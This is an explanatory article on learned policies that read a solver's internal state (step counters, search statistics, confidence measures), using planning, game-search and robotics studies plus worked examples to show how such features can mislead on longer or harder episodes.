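# Learned decision policies that use a solver's internal state: why they can fail on longer or harder episodes

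## What are solver-internal features, and what counts as a longer or harder episode?

A solver is an algorithm that works step by step towards a solution, such as a plan for a robot's movements, a short delivery route or a trained neural network. Nearly all solvers repeatedly face some choice as they run, for example which part of the problem to split next, how long to keep searching or how large a step to take. Programmers have traditionally settled such choices with hand-written rules. Researchers now often replace the rule with a learned decision policy, a function fitted by machine learning to data from earlier runs.

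Many of these policies take solver-internal features as inputs. These are statistics about the solver's running state, such as the number of steps so far or the quality of the best solution yet. They can improve decisions on problems like those in training, but they may mislead the policy when a run lasts longer, or a problem is harder, than anything in training. Testing this takes some care because "longer", "harder" and "worse" are easy to confuse.

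### The solver as a loop

Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, describe a solver through three routines. One, called init, puts the solver into a starting state for a given instance, meaning one concrete problem such as a single day's deliveries. Another, called step, advances the solver, and a test called is_final ends the run. The decision point sits just before each step:

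s₀ = init(i)

θₜ = π(sₜ, i)

sₜ₊₁ = step(sₜ, i, θₜ)

Here i is the instance, sₜ is the solver's state after t steps, π is the policy and θₜ is the setting it chooses. The last two lines repeat until is_final(sₜ, i) holds.

One case study concerns Fast Downward, a program that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It searches through possible situations and at each step "expands" one of them, which means working out what could follow. To choose which situation to expand, it uses a heuristic, a formula that estimates the remaining distance to the goal. Fast Downward had four heuristics in this study, and the learned policy picked one of them at every expansion.

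The loop fits the standard terms of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a policy learns by trial and error. *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost, 2018) describes this mapping, treating the algorithm's internal state as the environment. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the solver's memory and the instance. The action is the policy's choice. An episode is one complete run, from the start of a problem to its solution, failure or time limit, and the horizon is the number of decisions in that run. A reward is a number that scores a step, and training aims for a high total reward, called the return. In the Fast Downward study, each expansion had a reward of −1, so the return was minus the number of expansions, and a good policy reached the goal in few expansions.

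The two main ways to obtain such a policy are imitation learning and RL. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy the decisions an expert rule makes on training problems. Bengio and colleagues give the example of strong branching, a rule for integer-programming solvers that tries out many possible splits before committing to one. It chooses well but slowly, and a trained copy can replace it in a fraction of the time. The copy gets a target answer for every decision and no reward, so training measures how closely it matches the expert, not how the run turns out. In RL, the policy has no expert to copy. It tries actions and shifts towards those that led to a higher return, and the informative reward may arrive only at the end of the episode.

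### Instance features and internal features

A policy usually receives a list of numbers computed from the state, called features, rather than the full state. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that if φ(s, i) = φ(s′, i′), where φ is the function that computes the features, the policy has to treat the two situations alike, however different they are otherwise. The choice of features therefore determines which situations the policy can distinguish. For example, a step counter allows the policy to act differently at step 10 and at step 1,000, even if the right decision is the same at both.

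Schede, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration*, divide a policy's inputs into two groups. Instance features describe the problem and stay the same throughout the run. In SAT solving, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, one such feature is the ratio of variables to clauses (the separate conditions that make up the formula). The other features encode the algorithm's internal state. The survey's examples are the current iteration of a local search, the current restart number of a SAT method and the quality of the current solution. A policy is then a map π: I × Q → Θ, where I stands for the instance features, Q for the internal features and Θ for the possible settings. Robots and games add inputs that fit neither group, such as the positions of moving obstacles, which change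 during the episode but aren't part of the solver's state.

The survey does not subdivide the internal features. They behave quite differently from one another when conditions change, so it helps to sort them into four kinds.

Progress counters, such as the iteration and restart numbers above, record how far the run has gone. A less obvious example comes from *Finding the Time to Think*, in which Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides how long a game-playing program searches before each move. In their timed versions of Go and Hex, the policy also received the time left on the clock. Each simulated continuation of the game used one unit of that time, so the time left was in effect the starting budget minus the amount of search so far.

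Accumulated histories store or add up what happened earlier in the run. CMA-ES is an optimiser that samples candidate solutions from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution after each batch, or generation. Adriaensen and colleagues trained a policy to set the step size in CMA-ES. The policy's inputs included a cumulative path length, which summarises the distribution's recent movement, and the step sizes and changes in solution quality over the previous 40 generations. Runs lasted 50 generations, so by the end the 40-generation history covered most of the episode.

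Other internal quantities scale with the size of the problem. For each heuristic in Fast Downward, the recorded statistics were the largest, smallest and average distance estimate over the possible next states, the variance of those estimates and the number of such states. A problem that needs a 200-step plan tends to produce larger distance estimates than one that needs 20 steps. The policy received the change in each statistic since the previous expansion instead of the raw value, which removes part of the dependence on size. The list also contained the number of the current expansion, which would be a constant 1 if it was also encoded as a change.

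Confidence estimates indicate how good the solver's current answer is likely to be. The policy of Muppidi and colleagues received the game-playing program's value estimate, a prediction of how well things will go from the current position. Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, used more elaborate measures. Their policy decides how long a robot commits to one plan while its planner computes the next. The planner samples K candidate trajectories and gives each a weight wᵢ, higher for better candidates, with the weights adding up to 1. The effective sample size is

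ESS = 1 / (K Σ wᵢ²).

ESS is 1 if all candidates have equal weight and 1/K if one candidate has all the weight, which is 0.01 for a hundred candidates. A low value means that a few trajectories dominate the plan. A high value is ambiguous, as the paper acknowledges, because the candidates may be equally good either when the search has already converged on a solution or when the landscape is flat. The policy also received the time until a predicted trajectory first breaks a constraint, and the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of nearby objects. Only the last measure compares the planner's model with the world, so it is the only one that can directly show that the model is wrong.

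These kinds of features overlap. For example, visit counts in a search tree accumulate over the run, grow with the search budget, and often also serve as a sign of confidence in a move.

### Longer is not the same as harder

Bengio and colleagues expect solvers with learned components to fail on instances that are too far from the training data. Such instances are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different distribution than the training problems. They can differ from the training data in many ways, two of which matter for solver-internal features. Under a length shift, test episodes need more decisions than training episodes, but the decisions are of the same kind. Under a difficulty shift, progress is slower or errors have worse consequences, regardless of episode length.

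A solver that multiplies the remaining error by 0.9 at every step needs 44 steps to reduce the error to a hundredth of its starting value and 88 steps to reduce it to a ten-thousandth. Requiring the higher precision is a pure length shift, because the episode has twice as many decisions but each step is as effective as before. If a different problem causes each step to multiply the error by 0.99, and the run still stops after 44 steps, 64% of the error remains. This is a pure difficulty shift, because the horizon is the same but each step removes less of the error. A step counter would go beyond the values seen in training under the length shift. Under the difficulty shift it would stay within them, but the same count would correspond to a larger remaining error.

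If the solver runs on the slow problem until the error falls to a hundredth, it takes 459 steps, so the episode is both longer and harder. This combination is common because many solvers run until they finish, which probably explains why length and difficulty are so often treated as the same thing. The two also overlap in research on language models. *DyCon* (2026), a method for controlling how long such models reason, uses reasoning length as a proxy for difficulty because harder problems of a similar type tend to take longer. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) treats generalisation to longer sequences as one topic and generalisation from easy to hard tasks as a more general one. Yet *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) illustrates easy-to-hard generalisation with a model trained on 3-step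 planning and tested on 5-step planning, which appears to be a change in length.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a family of arithmetic puzzles, to separate size from novelty more carefully. It measures success on puzzles larger than those in training separately from success on unfamiliar combinations of known operations at a fixed puzzle size. According to the paper, the two are often conflated. The second measurement tests novelty rather than difficulty as such, but the same method of holding size fixed can be used to separate harder episodes from longer ones.

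Experiments on solvers vary in how well they separate the shifts in length and difficulty. In the CMA-ES study, training and test runs both stopped after 50 generations, so length was constant. The test used 12 functions that had not appeared in training, but they were not chosen for being harder. Over five training runs, the learned policies significantly beat the standard hand-designed rule on between 8 and 10 of the 12. The Fast Downward study mainly changed length, testing on new instances of the same kinds of problem. Training runs ended after at most 7,500 expansions, while test runs had a five-minute limit, so any test run that went past 7,500 expansions was longer than every training run. The instances that need so many expansions are presumably also harder, so this study does not isolate length either. *SAT-ACT* (2026) applies trained policies for SAT solvers to a "hard" set whose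 formulas are also substantially larger, so it changes size and difficulty together.

A third case study by Adriaensen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of length. The policy controls the learning rate, which sets how much a neural network's parameters change at each training step. It learned from runs of 300 to 1,000 steps on subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In a test of 2,000 steps on the full collection, the learned controllers still beat the best fixed learning rate. The test network was somewhat larger in its early layers than any in training, so length was not quite the only difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the test runs lasted 6,000 or 12,000 steps. The controllers matched or beat the best fixed rate for the first 1,000 steps but failed to reach the best final performance. Length may have contributed, since the longest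 training run was 1,000 steps, but the images and the network had also changed, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

An episode's length depends partly on the policy, because a bad policy turns easy problems into long episodes. A fair test therefore has to define length by something independent of the policy being tested, such as the number of steps a fixed reference rule takes on the same instance.

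### Three meanings of "degrades"

If a policy with solver-internal features does worse on longer or harder episodes, comparing it with a similar policy without those features can show whether they are to blame. Magnino and colleagues made a related comparison in robot navigation using an ablation, an experiment that removes one input and measures what changes. Over 300 episodes per variant, the full policy succeeded in 98% of episodes, compared with 86% without the planner statistics and 74% with the statistics alone. This is direct evidence that the statistics help under training conditions, but the experiment did not include longer or harder episodes than those in training. It also did not test the removal of all internal features, because the reduced policy still received its own previous time budget and the plan in progress.

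Running the same two policies on harder scenarios could have one of three outcomes. The first row of this table shows the actual results, and the numbers in the other rows are invented.

| Outcome | With planner statistics | Without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenarios (Magnino and colleagues) | 98% | 86% | +12 |
| General drop (invented) | 80% | 68% | +12 |
| Shrinking advantage (invented) | 72% | 68% | +4 |
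| Reversal (invented) | 60% | 68% | −8 |

We should expect any policy to do worse on harder problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds that language models generalise less well as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems widens, and this finding does not depend on solver statistics. A fall from 98% to 80% is therefore not evidence against the features, at least until we know how the other policy did.

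A shrinking advantage is more informative, since the statistics may have become less useful under the new conditions, though they still help. The gap can also close for reasons unrelated to the features. For example, the difference is zero on problems so hard that neither policy ever succeeds. Whether the advantage shrinks also depends on how it is measured. If the success rates fell from 98% and 86% to 49% and 43%, the advantage would halve in percentage points but stay the same as a ratio.

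On one family of hard formulas, *SAT-ACT* reports 28% fewer conflicts (dead ends in the search) than the baseline solver, and this gain persists without retraining. The result supports the learned policy as a whole, but it is only indirect evidence about any particular input to the policy, because the baseline differs from the policy in much more than its features.

Only a reversal, where a policy with the features performs worse than an otherwise equal policy without them, shows that the features hurt. The two policies must have the same architecture, training problems and training budget, and the one without the features must be trained without them from the start. Blanking out an input in a finished policy is a different experiment, because the rest of the policy was trained to work with that input.

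The CIFAR-10 result is easy to mistake for a reversal, because the controller and the fixed learning rate that beat it in the end were chosen on different problems. The controller computes the learning rate as exp(λ₀ + λ₁φ₁ + … + λ₄φ₄), where φ₁ to φ₄ are statistics of the training run and the λ's are learned weights. Setting λ₁ to λ₄ to zero gives a fixed learning rate, which is why the winning rate looks like the same policy without its features. But the controller's weights were learned from short runs on MNIST, while the fixed rate was picked in hindsight as the best of several on CIFAR-10 itself. A matched comparison would have selected the fixed rate on the same short MNIST runs.

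## Why give a policy access to the solver's internal state?

The main reason is that the right decision often depends on how the search is going, which a description of the problem doesn't show. With the robot and the obstacles in the same positions, a robot's planner may already have found a good route, or it may still be comparing poor ones. A policy that receives only the positions has to choose the same planning time in both cases.

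### The value of computation

Metareasoning is the study of how a program should divide its time between computing and acting. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines as the expected improvement in the final decision from carrying out a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. If no available computation has a positive value, the program should stop computing and act.

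In one test problem, a program predicts whether a price will go up or down. It gains 1 point for a correct prediction and loses 1 for a wrong one. Before predicting, it can collect pieces of evidence, each of which points up or down, but it loses a small amount of its score for each piece. The program's internal state is a tally of the evidence so far.

With no evidence, the prediction is a coin flip and the expected score is 0. If all possible biases in the evidence are equally likely at the outset, a first piece raises the chance of a correct prediction to 2/3 and the expected score to 0.33. When the tally is five pieces each way, the prediction is again a coin flip, but another piece would raise the expected score only to 0.08. The question and the current chance of answering it correctly are the same in both cases, so only the tally shows that further evidence has become much less useful.

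A tally of one to nil shows why the definition includes later computations. The next piece of evidence can only extend the lead or produce a tie. Neither result would make the opposite prediction better, so that piece has no value on its own. Two more pieces can reverse the lead, and together they raise the expected score from 0.33 to 0.40. A myopic rule, which treats each computation as the last, would stop at one to nil even if the fee were only 0.01. The myopic assumption is popular because it makes the calculation manageable, and *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) uses it for planners.

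Callaway and colleagues instead trained a policy to estimate the value of computation from a few quantities that depend on the program's current beliefs, such as the gain from one more piece of evidence and the gain from perfect information. On the prediction problem, it scored 7% to 36% higher than the myopic rule wherever collecting more than one piece was optimal, and at most about 5% below the best possible policy. Every episode was limited to 29 pieces of evidence, so the result doesn't cover longer ones. The best weights for the inputs also depended on the fee, so the same inputs can need different weights when conditions change. In a fit to the exact value of computation, the weight on the gain from perfect information fell from 0.76 at a fee of 0.001 to zero at a fee of 0.1.

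A robot needs no explicit fee, because the world keeps moving while it plans. Magnino and colleagues define the value of a planning budget h as Q(s, h), the expected return from using that budget in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value of planning for h steps instead of one is then

Q(s, h) − Q(s, 1).

If a long planning period makes a collision more likely, the expected return falls, so the formula already includes the cost of delay.

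### What the solver's state can reveal

Apart from random sampling, the problem and the solver's code determine how a search will turn out. A policy could in principle predict the result from the problem alone, but the prediction might take as much computation as the search. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) argue that for planners that handle uncertain environments, calculating how the planner's state will evolve on a problem is at least as hard as solving the problem. A solver already produces statistics as it searches, so a policy can use them with almost no extra computation.

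Some internal statistics also contain information that a snapshot of the world lacks. If obstacles move faster than the planner's model predicts, their current positions may look normal, but the planner's recent predictions will have been wrong. Magnino and colleagues derive a limit on how such errors grow while a robot follows a plan without correcting it. If eⱼ is the expected error after j steps, δ is the most that the model's inaccuracy can add per step and L is the most by which existing errors can multiply per step, then

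eⱼ ≤ L eⱼ₋₁ + δ.

With δ = 1 cm and no initial error, the limit after five steps is 5 cm if L = 1 and about 13 cm if L = 1.5. A policy that receives a measure of this mismatch can have the robot follow a plan for less time when the model becomes unreliable.

Internal features might help a policy generalise. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a policy to choose between a fast reactive controller and a slow planner. They kept the raw state of the environment out of its inputs, because otherwise the policy would face unfamiliar inputs whenever the controller did. Instead, the policy received an uncertainty score, which for continuous actions measures how much several copies of the controller disagree. An unfamiliar maze could still produce a familiar level of disagreement. In their ablations, the uncertainty score and the recent history of observations were the most important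 inputs. These results are encouraging, but the unfamiliar tasks were new to the controller, so success on them doesn't establish that the policy itself would transfer to new conditions.

There is also a mathematical reason to want informative features in long episodes. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, consider a policy that sees only a summary of the problem and the planner's state. Suppose that any two situations with the same summary differ by at most ε in the optimal value of each action. The best policy based on the summary then costs at most

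2 ε C H²

more than the best policy with full information, where C is the largest possible cost of a step and H limits the expected number of steps. If H doubles, this worst-case loss quadruples. The actual loss may be far smaller, and the result assumes that the policy is optimal for its inputs, which a policy trained on short episodes may not be.

### How much the features add under training conditions

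In the navigation experiments of Magnino and colleagues, the policy chose how long the robot would commit to its current plan, measured in control periods of 0.1 seconds. A longer commitment gave the planner more time, but the robot couldn't react to changes in the meantime. The policy was trained with RL, with a large penalty for collisions. The table compares the policy's success rates with those of three fixed commitments over 100 episodes per scenario.

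| Scenario | Learned policy | 1 period | 5 periods | 9 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier: a wall and three moving obstacles | 97% | 12% | 73% | 63% |
| Merging lane: a crossing robot and three moving obstacles | 100% | 100% | 63% | 61% |
| Highway: five obstacles moving sideways | 99% | 78% | 92% | 8% |

No fixed commitment did well in all three scenarios. In the merging lane, the learned policy began with long planning periods to find a safe route, then reduced the commitment to a single period while passing the crossing robot.

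The best fixed commitment succeeded in 76% of episodes, averaged over the scenarios. In the ablation described earlier, the policy reached 86% without the planner statistics (effective sample size, time to a broken constraint and model mismatch), so its other inputs were enough to beat every fixed commitment. With the statistics it reached 98%, or about 6 failures in 300 episodes instead of 42.

The statistics alone gave 74%, about the same as the best fixed commitment, so they seem useful mainly in combination with the other inputs. One statistic, the effective sample size, is roughly the share of candidate trajectories that contribute to the plan, so it is 0.1 if ten out of a hundred share all the weight equally. A high value can mean two different things, and the positions of the obstacles may help to show which.

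The 12-point gap between 98% and 86% has a sampling error of about 2 points, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of test episodes. The paper doesn't report how much the gap varies between training runs. The policy worked on a real robot without retraining, but this tested transfer from simulation to hardware on the same kind of task, not longer or harder episodes.

In a second task, a quadrotor carried a load on a cable and had to settle at two targets in turn. The learned policy used long planning periods in steady flight and short ones near the targets, and succeeded in 80% of trials, while every fixed commitment failed. Removing the planner statistics lowered the average return, although each variant had only 20 test episodes.

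The statistics made no difference in Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The policy learned to choose eight periods at every decision, so its results matched those of the best fixed commitment exactly. Magnino and colleagues attribute this to the planner's exact model, the lack of disturbances to the block, and a reward that didn't increase for finishing earlier or computing less. Information about the search can't improve a policy's decisions if the same decision is always best.

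In the 2024 study by Budd and colleagues, the benefit also varied between tasks. They trained policies with and without the planner's features, with eight training runs per variant, and tested them on 1,000 new problems. The policies decided when to stop planning and also adjusted a setting of the planner. In a treasure-hunting task, removing the features significantly increased the combined cost of planning and acting. The planner in this task can suddenly find a much better treasure after making little progress, so the time already spent is a poor predictor of how much further planning will help. In a racetrack task, removing the features made almost no difference. In both tasks, removing the problem description, which included the cost of planning time, did more harm than removing the planner's features.

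Budd and colleagues (2026) replaced a single internal feature, the planner's estimate of the long-run cost of pausing to plan, with the immediate cost of the pause. The average excess cost, relative to an optimal policy with no planning cost, rose by 10% in one task and didn't change significantly in the other. The estimate's true effect may be larger, because the policy could largely reconstruct it from its other inputs. Both studies are direct evidence that internal features can help, but their test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems.

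### Which inputs a trained policy relies on

Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network, called the gate, to decide how long a fixed game-playing planner should search. The planner combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game continues during the search while the planner's network supplies quick moves. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same during the search, but the player's clock runs down. The gate achieved the highest score in all five games.

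| Game | Learned gate | Best fixed budget | Best hand-written schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2370 | 2149 | – |
| Tetris | 45.6 | 27.6 | – |
| Snake | 16.54 | 14.91 | – |
| Speed Hex | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Speed Go | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The Hex and Go scores are average results from head-to-head games, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

These scores are evidence that adapting search time helps, but they don't show how much the internal features contribute, because the fixed budgets and schedules used for comparison have no gate. Much of the difficulty is also visible on the board. In Tetris, the gate acted almost immediately when the board was nearly empty and usually planned for longer when it was crowded.

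The gate receives the game observation, 128 internal activations from the planner's network and the network's estimate of the position's value. In the first three games, it also receives the number of steps so far, and in the other two, the remaining time. The activations and the value estimate come from one pass through the network before the search begins, so they describe the planner's first assessment of a position and contain nothing about the progress of the search.

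An appendix to the paper reports tests that set one input at a time to zero in the finished gates. The table gives the resulting change in score.

| Input set to zero | Pac-Man | Tetris | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game observation | +6% | −22% | −2% |
| Step count | −30% | −15% | +5% |
| Planner's activations | −19% | −25% | +3% |
| Planner's value estimate | −2% | 0% | +6% |

Small changes in this table may be noise, since the intact gates scored 5% lower in Pac-Man and 8% lower in Snake than in the main experiment. The value estimate, the most obvious measure of confidence, had no clear effect in any game. The activations mattered in Pac-Man and Tetris, but the Snake score doesn't support the paper's description of their removal as "consistently disruptive".

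Removing the step count in Pac-Man caused the largest loss, and the gate there also tended to choose shorter searches later in the episode. It had evidently learned to rely on how much of the episode had passed, which could become a problem in longer games. This evidence is indirect, though, because Muppidi and colleagues didn't retrain the gates without the step count.

The choice of planner had an even larger effect. For each of the three real-time games, Muppidi and colleagues trained four planners, each with a different fixed delay between the start of a search and the resulting move, and tested every planner with every delay. In Tetris with a two-frame delay, the planner trained with a one-frame delay scored 85.0, and the one trained with the two-frame delay scored 11.4. These tests involved no gates, so they don't show how well a trained gate would work with a different planner. The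 gate would probably need retraining, because the same activation can mean different things in two separately trained networks.

### Longer searches

Muppidi and colleagues tested the gates for Speed Hex and Speed Go with five clock settings from 300 to 4,100 units. The gates mostly chose the shortest search with 300 units and used the longer options much more often with 4,100. The twelve clock settings used to train the Speed Go gate ranged from 100 to 5,700 units and included all five test settings, although the paper describes the result as generalisation across budgets. A larger clock also mainly allows more search per move, while the number of moves depends on the game. The test episodes were therefore neither longer nor harder than the training episodes in the sense that matters here.

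Some runs on separate hardware had harder timing conditions. In Tetris, the slowest graphics processor missed about half of its deadlines at the highest frame rate. But these runs did not include a gate without the planner's features for comparison.

An earlier study, *Learning to Stop* (Lan, Tsai and colleagues, 2020), tested longer searches more directly by training networks to decide when a tree search can end early. In Go on the full-size board, the search needed only one of its 6,400 simulations to settle on a best move in more than 62% of positions, so stopping early could save a lot of time. An older hand-written rule, called STOP, ends the search when the second-best move can no longer catch up in visits. If the limit is 1,600 simulations and the two leading moves have 900 and 300 visits, the remaining 400 simulations can raise the second to at most 700, so the search stops. This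 rule never changes the chosen move, but it can't end a search before the halfway point.

Lan and colleagues trained two networks to predict whether the search was still unsettled, meaning that its leading move, now or later, might be clearly worse than its final choice. One network received only the board as input. The other also received search statistics for each move, including its share of the visits, its average value and the spread of that value. These three figures were given for the whole search and for its most recent half, because comparing the two can show that the search is switching to a different move.

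They left out the number of simulations so far and the maximum number because both would exceed their training values in a longer search. A raw visit count also keeps growing during a search, but a share of visits always lies between 0 and 1. They also hid either the board or the search statistics in half of the training examples so that the network wouldn't depend too heavily on either.

The main experiments used NoGo, a relative of Go, with a limit of 1,600 simulations in training. The second network learned only from searches that had reached 160 simulations. Against an opponent that always used all 1,600, the board-only network won 49% of games with an average of 801 simulations. Adding a check of the search statistics after 800 simulations reduced the average to 591, with a win rate of 48.5%. When the board-only network stopped searches often enough to save a similar number of simulations,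 it won only about 43% of games.

Lan and colleagues then raised the limit to 6,400 simulations for both players without retraining. The board-only network won 48% of games with an average of 3,914 simulations. With three checks of the search statistics, the average fell to 2,453 simulations and the win rate was 46.5%, which is within sampling error of 48%. An ordinary search with 2,400 simulations won only 34%. The statistics remained useful in searches up to four times as long as those in training.

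The shift was in the length of the search, and the number of stopping decisions hardly changed. The last check came after 1,600 simulations, so the network never had to interpret a larger search. The comparison also isn't fully matched, because the board-only network could stop the search only at the beginning.

The results were similar on a 9×9 Go board, where games started from a public collection of openings to test unfamiliar positions. With three checks, the program used 59% of the full search at the training limit of 1,600 simulations and 58% at a limit of 3,200. It won about 45% of games at both limits.

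## How can these features mislead a policy on longer or harder episodes?

Write φ for the features that a policy receives at a decision and a* for the best action there (in imitation learning, the expert's action). Training episodes produce pairs of φ and a* with some distribution p, which splits into two factors:

p(φ, a*) = p(φ) p(a* | φ).

Longer or harder episodes have their own distribution, q. It can differ from p because feature values occur with different frequencies (q(φ) ≠ p(φ)) or because the same values require different actions (q(a* | φ) ≠ p(a* | φ)). Either change can make a trained policy fail. Solver-internal features are especially prone to both changes because the policy's own choices influence them and many are by-products of a problem's difficulty.

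### Values outside the training range

An iteration counter is the simplest case. If every training run ended within 1,000 steps, training does not constrain what the policy does at step 1,001, so two policies that agree on every training decision could make opposite decisions there.

How a policy behaves in longer episodes depends on its form. For example, a policy might set a solver's step size to exp(−0.05t) at step t, which worked well in training runs of 100 steps. The step size is 0.0067 at step 100 but about 0.000000002 at step 400, so by then the solver has practically stopped moving, however far it is from a solution.

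A neural network can also fail when one of its inputs grows very large. The policy network of Magnino and colleagues consists of tanh units, whose outputs flatten out near −1 or 1 when their inputs are extreme. Their policy had no step counter, but in a similar network with one, a very large count could push many units to these limits. The other inputs would then have little effect, and the policy would make much the same choice at every later step.

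Forward training, an older algorithm, depends on the step number in an extreme way because it fits a separate policy for each step. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) call it impractical when the horizon is large or undefined. A run that lasts one step longer than planned would have no policy for its final decision. A single policy with a step counter would still produce an output at that step, but nothing in the training data supports it.

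Treating each step separately also requires more data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds the loss from imitating a deterministic expert when every step can affect the reward. The bound grows in proportion to the horizon if all steps share one rule, but with the square of the horizon if each step has its own rule.

Unlike a counter, a countdown such as the clock in the timed games of Muppidi and colleagues would take unfamiliar values at the start of a game and familiar ones at the end if the time budget were larger than any in training. Other features can leave their training range much faster than a clock does. For example, the number of nodes in a search tree can grow exponentially with depth.

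Dividing a counter by the step limit keeps it between 0 and 1, but it may still mislead the policy when the limit changes. A value of 0.5 would mean step 50 under a limit of 100 and step 5,000 under a limit of 10,000. If the solver makes most of its progress in the first few hundred steps, the policy needs to make different decisions at these two steps, even though the value is the same.

### Familiar values with a different meaning

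A feature value often has more than one possible cause. If z stands for the cause, then

p(a* | φ) = Σ p(a* | φ, z) p(z | φ),

where the sum runs over all possible causes. A policy that receives only φ has to act on the mix of causes in its training data. If harder problems change the mix, the best action for a given φ can change even though the right response to each cause stays the same.

The effective sample size used by Magnino and colleagues can mislead a policy because it can be high both when a search has converged and when the landscape is flat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of high values in training come from converged searches, where more planning is pointless, so the policy learns to plan briefly when the value is high. If 70% of high values on harder problems come from flat landscapes, where a longer search would find a better route, planning briefly is wrong in most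 of these cases. Other inputs can prevent this only if they still distinguish the two cases on the harder problems.

### A stopping rule on harder and longer runs

A constructed example shows how much damage a change in a feature's meaning can do. A rule stops a solver after 15 steps in a row without an improvement, and its only input is the number of steps since the last improvement. This number never exceeds 15, so it stays within its training range on every problem.

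On the training problems, each step has a 0.2 probability of improving the solution until the solver has found its best one. The rule stops too early if an improvement is still to come but none arrives within 15 steps. The probability of this is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. On harder problems, where each step has a 0.05 probability of an improvement, it is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

Fifteen steps without an improvement also mean something different on the harder problems. Suppose each improvement has a 50% chance of being the last. After 15 steps without another, the chance that more are still to come is about 3% on the training problems and 32% on the harder ones. φ is 15 in both cases, but stopping may be the best action on the training problems and a bad one on the harder ones.

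A run that needs five improvements has to get through five waiting periods without a wrong stop. The table gives the probability of this, along with the results of a rule that always runs the solver for 35 steps, regardless of progress. On the training problems, 35 steps is the average length of a run under the 15-step rule.

| Run | Stop after 15 steps without improvement | Always run 35 steps |
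|---|---|---|
| Training: five improvements, probability 0.2 per step | 84% | 86% |
| Longer: twenty improvements, probability 0.2 per step | 49% | almost 0% |
| Harder: five improvements, probability 0.05 per step | 4% | 3% |

If nothing stopped them early, the runs in the second and third rows would both take 100 steps on average, but the 15-step rule succeeds about eleven times as often on the runs with more improvements as on those with slower progress. In the runs with more improvements, each stopping decision is as reliable as in training, and success falls only because there are more decisions to get wrong. In the runs with slower progress, each decision is much less reliable.

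Raising the threshold from 15 to 22 steps would bring success on the longer runs to 86%, but the harder runs would need a threshold of 66 steps to get back to 84%.

The fixed rule does no better than the stopping rule on the harder runs and fails almost completely on the longer ones. The feature therefore misleads the stopping rule on harder problems but doesn't make it worse than the fixed rule. The stopping rule would do worse only against a better alternative, such as a policy that could identify the harder problems from their instance features and give them more time.

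### Errors that feed back into the policy's inputs

Unlike a wrong answer in an ordinary prediction task, a wrong choice inside a solver often changes the policy's next input, because each choice changes the running state from which the next features are computed. Some features also record earlier choices directly, such as the previous time budget in the policy of Magnino and colleagues.

Their robot also carries errors over from one plan to the next, because the planner prepares each new plan while the robot carries out the old one. The new plan therefore starts from a predicted position that may be wrong, and the previous section's limit on prediction errors starts from this error instead of zero. In the earlier example, where existing errors grow by a factor of up to 1.5 per step, a commitment of five steps can leave the next plan with a starting error of 13 cm. Five steps into that plan,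 the limit is 113 cm. These are worst cases, but they show how one long commitment can raise the model mismatch that the policy receives at its next decision.

RL trains a policy on the results of its own choices, while behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation learning, trains it only on situations that the expert reached. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car whose inputs include its previous action. Human drivers who are braking usually continue to brake, so copying the previous action predicts their behaviour well. But if the car brakes once by mistake, that action becomes an input and the car keeps braking.

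**The compounding-error bound.** Suppose that a policy π disagrees with the expert π* in a fraction e of the situations that the expert encounters. Let T be the horizon and J the expected total cost of an episode, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Ross and colleagues state the standard bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T² e.

The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. Suppose that e = 0.001 and that the policy never recovers from a mistake. On average, a run of 100 steps then has 4.9 spoiled steps and one of 200 has 18.8, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

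Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. Imagine two symbols that simply alternate. After one mistake, even a correct application of the rule gives the wrong symbol, until a second mistake happens to put the sequence right. The expected number of mistakes is

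T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹) / (4e) + 1/2.

With e = 0.01, this is 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 28.7 in 100 steps. A model that always received the correct previous item would average 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 1 in 100 steps.

**How DAgger improves the bound.** Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains the policy on situations that it reaches itself. It works as follows:

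1. The expert solves some problems, and a first policy learns to copy its decisions.
2. The learned policy runs on training problems, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action.
3. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the combined data.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation problems.

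The relevant error rate e is now the one in the policy's own situations. Let u be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert makes all later decisions. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u T e.

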